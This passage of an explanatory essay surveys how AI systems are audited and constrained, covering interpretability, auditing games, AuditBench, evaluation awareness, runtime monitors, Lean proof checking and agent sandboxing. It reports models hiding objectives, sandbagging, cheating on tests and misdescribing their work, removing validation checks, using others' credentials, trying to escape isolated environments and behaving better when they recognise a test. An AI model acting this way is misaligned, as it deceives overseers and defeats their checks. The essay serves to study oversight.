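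Tests that consist of a single question can also miss misuse that is spread across a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and it fails the tested model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. This standard is much stricter, because a model that handles each message properly 98% of the time gets through a ten-message conversation only 82% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

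Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Ryan's report, they can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options. A model may have seen the questions in training or may find a shortcut to a passing score. The AI judges that grade many of these tests may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. In a test that Anthropic introduced in August, a model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

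These recommendations would improve tests for behaviours that people already think to check. But the first recommendation is to define the behaviour being tested, and nobody would have thought to test the bird-name model for opinions about women.

### What an examiner needs and gets

An audit can start from less specific suspicions. Its four main methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
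|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internal activity | The model's parameters and some prompts | Break the activity down into recognisable features | Concepts active at each point in a text |
| Before-and-after comparison | Two versions and the same prompts | Subtract one version's activity from the other's | What the training changed |
| Training-data screening | The data and the model before training | Score each example for a trait | Examples likely to instil that trait |
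| Automated questioning | A way to talk to the model | An AI agent asks questions, forms suspicions and tests them | Suspected behaviours, with transcripts |

An outside tester who can only chat with a model is limited to the last of these.

### Reading internal activity

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list seldom stands for one idea, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

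h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that pattern in this text. Nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another model works out what a feature stands for by examining the texts where it is strongest, then gives it a label, such as "criticism of government".

Two other tools do not use the dictionary. The logit lens converts the activations halfway through the model into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words.

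Researchers can also alter the activity and watch what happens. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of text, for example honest and dishonest answers. Adding it to the activations pushes the model towards the first kind:

new h = h + strength × (h on honest answers − h on dishonest answers)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from the model's internal activity that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A developer would fix this differently from an innocent mistake, although both look the same in a log of actions.

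A feature's label is the weak point because somebody chose it after looking at a sample of texts, and the feature may also respond to things that weren't in the sample. An active feature for regulation also doesn't show whether the model is for or against it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

When a developer retrains a model, examiners can concentrate on what changed by running the same text through both versions and subtracting the old activations from the new ones. In 2025, Julian Minder and others gave such differences to an AI agent and asked it what the training had been about. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported in *AuditBench* (2026) that the agent did significantly better than methods that could only prompt the model. Examiners may not always need to look inside the model, since Elias Kempf and others reported in 2026 that simple methods based on language models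 are competitive at comparing versions.

This approach suits developers who release updates every few weeks, because a small update should leave less to examine than a whole new model. Minder and others studied training on one subject, which alters a small, readable part of a model's activity. A round of general training changes much more, and its effects may be harder to read.

Subtraction also removes whatever the two versions have in common, so the comparison does not reveal a flaw that the new version inherits unchanged. An examiner who compared two successive versions of KataGo, both vulnerable to the ring attack, could therefore have missed the weakness.

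### Screening the training data

Screening is the one method that can give a warning before the model has learned anything. In a 2025 paper on what they call persona vectors, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others begin with a trait such as sycophancy. They compute a direction v for it in the same way as a steering vector, from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Each training example then gets a score:

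score = v · (h on the example's answer − h on the model's own answer)

A high score means the example's answer is more sycophantic than what the model would have written, so training on it should make the model more sycophantic. The developer can remove such examples, or read them first, while the old version stays in use.

Someone still has to name the traits to screen for. A list of bird names looks harmless to a human reader, and a screen for sycophancy probably wouldn't flag it. A screen for outdated social attitudes might, but someone would have to think of running it.

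In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the training data as it practises, so developers can't check that data in advance. They can check the tasks beforehand and monitor the attempts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists both checks among its evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that the company counts signs of misbehaviour at successive steps of training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

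### Auditing games with human teams

These methods are of little use unless someone has checked that they find real flaws. One way to check is an auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can count how often it is found.

In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to exploit errors in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same flaw in the same model.

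In a harder game in December 2025, Jordan Taylor and others trained models to sandbag, which means to do worse on a test than they can. Investigators who could only talk to the models could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* reports that false alarms weakened detection and that only further training on the same kind of task reliably removed the sandbagging. That training requires access to the model's parameters and suitable data, so outside evaluators usually cannot do it.

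Games with people are also slow to repeat. Organisers have to find qualified auditors, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

### Automated auditors in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play any number of times because it starts each run with no memory of the last. They trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

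They produced each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and on invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two kinds of training data and two levels of concealment make 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to each model, used whatever extra tool it had, and kept going until it had written 25,000 tokens. Then it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model and set of tools, with these average results:

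| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| A helper starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| A helper has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The helper in the last three rows is another AI model that produces many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

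Tools that read a model's internal activity did less well than the best ways of questioning it. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on models with the stronger concealment training. On one model, for example, the investigator found scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found this behaviour in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about government and regulation that led it to ask about them, and in 15 runs with a helper that supplied varied prompts.

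The investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time investigating those faults.

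The investigator's success varied most with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment. On the latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble.

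### How long an audit takes

At 50 to 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a small commercial model, the investigator would need four to eight minutes to write its 25,000 tokens. Waiting for the other model's answers would add to that, but the audit would still fit easily into the few days that testers may get before a release. The study ran 11,648 such audits (56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 runs each), more than human teams could do.

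Preparing the tools takes longer. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the autoencoder and the activation oracle in several stages before the investigator could use it. Researchers can reuse a model's autoencoder on a retrained version, as with the AuditBench models, but an entirely new model generally needs its own.

Running time was not the main obstacle in AuditBench. On the hardest models, the investigator failed in most runs whichever tool it had, and a slower release schedule would not by itself give it a better tool. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a more capable one with a larger budget might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of such tools as the agents improve. Developers would then have to assess the investigator as well.

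OpenAI already gives its auditing agents considerable computing power. The agents alter a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns these discoveries into fixed tests for later models. It has not published how often its auditors find known flaws.

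Some flaws appear only when a model is used for real work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing evaluations had not captured (quoted in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*). Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, OpenAI could pause access, write new tests based on the behavior it had seen, and strengthen the safeguards.

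### When a model recognises the test

Most of these methods rely on the model behaving in an audit as it would elsewhere. But a model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

In 2025, Needham and others made an early broad measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of each kind, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also mistook too many real conversations for tests.

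Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic investigated this in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remarked on being in a test about 13% of the time. During training, features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected an innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, but the test would still make the model look better than it is.

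Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. In a November 2026 system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

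That month, an outside tester, peralice, put Claude Fable 5.2 into environments that tempt a model to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which peralice calls very tentative, reports that the model cheated far less than any other. At first, peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary task with an exploitable flaw.

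Then peralice added one line to one of the tempting tasks, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats by a factor of about five. The research took a couple of days, so reading transcripts closely can still be quick.

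### Tests that make models look worse

In one case, OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

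Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models' beliefs about what the test was for seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings passed 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, which would make ignoring a warning the right answer, passed 22.8% of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation experimentally, telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

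This may also fit the change in Fable 5.2, since peralice added a line stating both that it was a test and what the test was about. But the two studies used different models and tasks. The test cases in the OpenAI study also only approximately match real ones, and six models are a small sample.

A test score may therefore be too high or too low, and evaluators can't correct it by a fixed amount. It is still useful for comparing models, because OpenAI found that models that did better in the test generally did better in real use. The company now tracks the gap directly, but warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Wiener's problem then applies to the tests too, because evaluators have to rebuild them as fast as developers improve their models.

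### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 5% of models have a serious flaw, and that an audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. If developers audit 1,000 models, 50 have a flaw. An audit that catches 60% of flaws clears 20 of these by mistake, along with about 902 of the 950 sound models. Of the 922 models with a clean audit, 20 have a serious flaw, or about 2.2%. In general,

chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

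where p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, d is the share of flaws that audits catch, and a is the false-alarm rate. With p and a both at 5%, the result depends on d as follows:

| Share of flaws caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% (AuditBench, hardest models) | 4.1% |
| 35.5% (AuditBench, chat only) | 3.5% |
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

Passing an audit that catches 95% of flaws makes a serious flaw 18 times less likely, while passing one that catches 22% lowers the probability only slightly. An alarm is not conclusive either, because with a 60% catch rate, 30 of the 1,000 models would set off a true alarm and about 47 a false one.

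The AuditBench rows are only a rough guide to real audits. The investigator could make ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. In a real audit, the model might have no flaw, and nine wrong guesses would be nine false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that develop over a model's whole training. But a developer with full access can combine several methods and use far more than 25,000 tokens.

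Auditors would have to find 59 different planted flaws in a row to show with 95% confidence that audits catch at least 95% of flaws. The arithmetic is the same as for clean test runs. If they found all 14 of the AuditBench behaviours, they could claim, with the same confidence, only that audits catch at least about 81%. Both calculations assume that the planted flaws are a fair sample of real ones, which nobody can check.

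Repeating an audit or adding assessors helps little if every attempt misses the same flaws. Using only chat, the AuditBench investigator found one model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it hardly ever found another model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

The catch rate falls further if the model can detect that it is being tested. An audit might catch 95% of flaws when the model doesn't detect it. If the model detects the audit and behaves well half the time, the catch rate falls to 47.5%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result rises from 0.3% to 2.8%.

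Developers reply that they don't rely on a single clean result. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use, controlled experiments and adversarial audits, and argues that together they give stronger evidence than any one alone. Anthropic bases some of its tests on real internal transcripts so that models find them harder to recognise as tests, and says it keeps separate arguments for safety in case one fails. After incidents in its cyber evaluations, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

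Combining methods helps when their failures have different causes. Screening data before training, for instance, is unaffected by whether the finished model can recognise a test. Monitoring, fixed tests and automated questioning all depend on the model's visible behaviour, so a single cause could make all three fail. Critics also say that companies don't justify the conclusions they draw from tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results on dangerous capabilities indicate that a model is safe. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to calling a highly test-aware model better aligned just because it scored better on an evaluation.

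OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because such obvious misbehaviour suggests that evaluators would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

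## Limiting what an unassessed system can do

Auditors have to repeat at least part of their work each time a developer retrains a model, and they can still miss a flaw. Engineers can sometimes avoid these problems by putting a small, simple part between the learned system and anything it could damage. If safety depends only on that part, people can assess it thoroughly and retrain the rest as often as they like, because even an update that makes the system useless should not make it dangerous.

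### A monitor and a backup

Engineers call this design runtime assurance when it governs a machine as it runs. A learned controller does the driving or flying, a simple monitor checks it, and a simple backup controller stands ready to take over. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state the machine could reach before the next check.
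3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over and, in a car, brakes.

The recoverable set is the set of states (positions, speeds and so on) from which the backup can keep the machine out of danger, whatever happens within stated assumptions. A car travelling at 60 mph towards a wall five metres away is already outside this set, because the backup can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to step in before the machine leaves the set, while everything still looks fine.

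*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes a rule of this kind for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It requires a car to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop without hitting it, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it physically can.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Half a second may pass before the next check and the response of the brakes, and in that time the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s², reaching 21 m/s. The backup can then brake at 6 m/s², and the car in front at 8 m/s²:

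distance before the brakes act = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

own braking distance = 21² / (2 × 6) = 36.75 m

braking distance of the car in front = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

required gap = 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m

If the gap is at least 22 metres, the learned controller's choice stands until the next check; otherwise, the backup brakes. The 22-metre threshold is calculated from the worst thing the controller could do, so it stays the same whatever the controller has learned, even if the developer installs a new version every day.

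According to Manheim, one can prove that cars never collide if they all obey such rules. The proof doesn't cover a human driver who cuts in ten metres ahead and puts a rule-abiding car outside its recoverable set.

### Simplex and shielding

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this type, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted to let engineers upgrade control software on a running machine without having to trust the upgrade. The new controller runs until the machine comes close to the edge of the recoverable set, and then an older, simpler controller takes over.

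Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off on its test car in Tempe, was roughly similar to a Simplex design. But a strict Simplex design requires proof that the braking would always stop the car in time, and nobody had proved that.

Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and others proposed, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers write a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. A program works out in advance which actions in each state could lead to breaking the rule, and the shield removes those actions from the learner's options.

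For example, a program might learn to run a valve that fills a 100-litre tank. Once open, the valve stays open for at least five seconds and lets in up to 4 litres a second, so each opening can add at least 20 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 80 litres. Below that level, the program can experiment freely. The shield works from the first day of training, so it also protects against damage during that period.

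The blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for Atari games was a kind of shield, but it learned from a person's decisions. The Road Runner program eventually found a corner of the screen where the blocker failed. A shield calculated from a correct rule and a correct model does not have such gaps, but engineers can write a complete model of a water tank much more easily than one of a city street.

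### How monitors and backups fail

A rough formula shows where accidents can still come from:

accident rate = (rate of dangerous proposals × share the monitor misses) + (rate of takeovers × share in which the backup fails)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the learned controller proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such proposal in 1,000. Misses then cause one accident per million hours. But a cautious monitor may also take over once every 10 hours, nearly always needlessly. If one takeover in 10,000 ends in an accident, takeovers cause one accident per 100,000 hours, ten times as many as misses. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed braking by a second to avoid hard stops for false alarms.

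The monitor also works only from what its sensors measure. If the distance sensor can read two metres too long, the monitor in the braking example must require a reading of 24 metres. Relying on a trained vision system to find the car in front is a worse problem, because people must then assess that system too, and the monitor is no longer as small and simple as it was supposed to be. A radar that measures the distance to any solid object, without classifying it, would avoid some of this problem.

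The assumptions can also go out of date. If rain halves how hard both cars can brake, the required gap rises from 22 metres to about 34. A monitor that still used the 22-metre gap could let the car run into the one in front while doing about 19 mph.

Retraining can change the share of dangers that a monitor misses, because a system that trains with the monitor in place may learn to exploit its blind spots, as the Road Runner program did. Testing the monitor against last month's controller would not reveal this. The braking calculation avoids the problem by allowing for any action the controller could take.

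Whether a backup is safe depends on how people use the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that pulls over when something goes wrong and waits for instructions. This backup relies on somebody being there to notice, which may no longer be the case once the company uses the car for deliveries.

### Fighter jets with learned pilots

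The US Air Force has let machine learning systems fly a fighter jet while their developers kept changing the software, even though an aircraft cannot pull over as a car can. The jet, the X-62A VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

In early December 2022, four developers flew their AI pilots on it over several days. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, described the flights in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). One of the developers was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Llorens worked when he wrote his warning. The AI pilots used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. They behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, but DARPA reported no major problems.

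*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023. That averages nearly 4,800 changed lines per flight and a flight every two weeks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programme also learned to load new AI software onto the jet quickly, sometimes in mid-flight. Lines of code are a poor measure of learning, since retraining can change everything a network does without altering any code. Still, hardly anyone could have fully assessed each version at that pace.

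The Air Force could accept this because safety pilots on board could disengage the AI without relying on it. The team also increased the danger in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres and only later flying the X-62A nose to nose against an F-16 with a human pilot. The jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that pilots have to step in on fewer than about 13% of flights. The software also changed during the testing, which weakens even that estimate. Officials wouldn't tell Defense News how often the AI beat the human pilot. They said the aim was to show that such systems could be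 tested safely, which is a weaker claim than that the systems are safe.

Uber's self-driving car in Tempe also had a person aboard who could take over, but she was looking at her phone. A test pilot is unlikely to do that in a dogfight, but in routine use a pilot's attention would be more likely to drift, as a driver's does on a familiar street. An air force also gains little from an AI that can fly a jet if every jet still needs a test pilot aboard.

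In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no way to get flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Air Force was meanwhile adapting more F-16s for AI tests under the VENOM programme. On 2 May, Frank Kendall, the Air Force's civilian head, flew in the front seat of the X-62A (U.S. Air Force, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*). His flight showed confidence in an arrangement that included a safety pilot, but it didn't provide a way to certify the aircraft.

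### Limits that people can adjust at their own pace

Nobody watches most learned systems as closely as a test pilot would. Manheim points out that speed is a large part of the reason for using AI, so making a system wait for a person's approval often defeats its purpose. If nobody can calculate a recoverable set either, a cruder limit may help, such as the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to restrict how far a price can move. Circuit breakers work without any theory of why prices move, but they give only weak assurance, because trading programs can still start a price trend and profit from it while staying within the limit.

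Manheim proposes a compromise called the dynamic safety envelope. The system acts at full speed within limits, while software monitors for signs that conditions have changed. People then review the limits rather than approving each decision.

His example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from live data. An attacker could run fake accounts whose messages gradually train the program to ban the attacker's critics. The program can keep learning unless a detector picks up a shift in the accounts' behaviour. It can then stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until somebody has reviewed the change.

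In 2018, Manheim knew of no system that worked this way, and he called the idea a stop-gap. The approach depends on the detector, and an attacker who changes the messages slowly enough might not trigger it.

Manheim and Homewood later distinguished control from oversight, which such proposals tend to mix. Control means acting before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly means finding failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid them next time. An emergency brake is a form of control, while the NTSB's investigation after the crash was oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, because people who find a fault must also be able to stop or change the system.

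They suggest a simple measure for supervision where nothing better is available:

coverage × detection × remediation

If supervisors check 90% of a bank's payments, spot 80% of the frauds among them and recover the money in half of those cases, they put right 36% of all frauds. If a system kills people, the harm cannot be reversed, so even perfect detection afterwards puts right none of the deaths, though it can still prevent further ones.

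Manheim and Homewood say that control without human oversight needs a formal description of every relevant system and situation, and that control theory also requires a known system and enough feedback from it. A general-purpose AI agent doesn't meet these conditions, although a fuel injector does.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

Mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, because mathematicians can define exactly what counts as a valid step. People can therefore check each proof and ignore how the system found it.

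Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" can be written formally as "if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k." The proof supplies k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel puts in the values, confirms that the rule applies, and accepts the proof. It would reject the proof if k were given as m − n.

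An AI system can find a Lean proof by any method, including guesswork, because Lean rejects wrong steps. Retraining the system doesn't change how Lean checks the proof. Readers still need to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). The computing cost was roughly $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

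A month later, about ten thousand AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. AI did much of the translating. Assessing whether the formal theorem had been proved therefore took about a fifth as long as the discovery, and few other cases come so close to what Wiener asked for.

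### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics, only some of it with such proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which a model attempted about 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. If one mathematician refereed one manuscript a week, all 722 would take nearly 14 years.

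About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to repository data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without one might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with catching the error, whereas Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

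Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only problems found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no Lean proof.

The formally checked results were also spread unevenly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Readers would then have had fewer manuscripts to start with, and could have relied on the theorems while working out what they meant.

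### A correct proof of something else

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a company never makes a loss, and defines profit as revenue minus costs, using Lean's natural numbers. These have no negative values, so Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0. The claim that profit is never below zero can then be proved for every company, including those that lose money.

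The Navier–Stokes result shows how easily readers can misjudge a theorem even when nobody has made such a mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the result applies to fluids driven by an outside force. Most people understand the famous problem to be about fluids without one, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the Lean check did not confirm the written argument.

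They also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the written version controls a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version uses five more. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more. The proofs of the two versions also sum different infinite series.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters mainly to people who want to learn from the written version or build on its lemmas. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) addresses this with a notice that its formal proof follows the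 written one at some steps and departs from it at others.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder, in general, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that for all cases. But the result concerns every possible text, and a competent reader can often check one particular statement and its definitions. That is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, so Lean still saves people a great deal of work, though it can't save them all of it.

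### When nobody can write the limit down

A monitor has no exact rule to enforce when an AI agent does open-ended office work, because there is no agreed formal definition of misleading a client, giving reckless medical advice or harming a company's reputation. By contrast, engineers can define a collision as zero distance between a car and another object, and mathematicians can define a valid proof.

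Software written by AI falls in between. If somebody has written a complete specification for a program, a proof can show that the program meets it. Manheim and Homewood point out that real-time human oversight of AI-written changes to code means little, because even the programmers working on a complex system often don't understand what a change will affect.

Developers therefore limit what an agent can reach, such as files, networks or money. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. They object that such limits don't determine what an agent has the authority to do. For example, an agent may need access to a company's bank account to pay its bills, but that access also lets it pay for things nobody approved. A cap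 of $100 per payment limits the loss, but a payment under the cap may still be one that nobody approved.

Isolation can fail as well. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, but no court has ruled on this allegation yet.

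Some limits exist only inside the model. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. Because these limits are learned, people have to assess them again in every new version, whereas a spending cap in a bank's software stays the same whichever version makes the payments.

Even a tightly confined system affects the people who read its answers. An agent that can't send email or spend money can still give an engineer a wrong figure for the strength of a beam, and restricting its network access won't stop the engineer from using that figure.

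## Holding training and release to the pace of assessment

Even when no one can limit what a system might do, its developer can still hold it back until people have assessed it. Llorens wanted machines to learn no faster than people can teach them, but he named no mechanism. One possible mechanism is a gate, a rule written in advance that stops work on a model at a set point until the developer has the evidence to continue.

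### How a gate works

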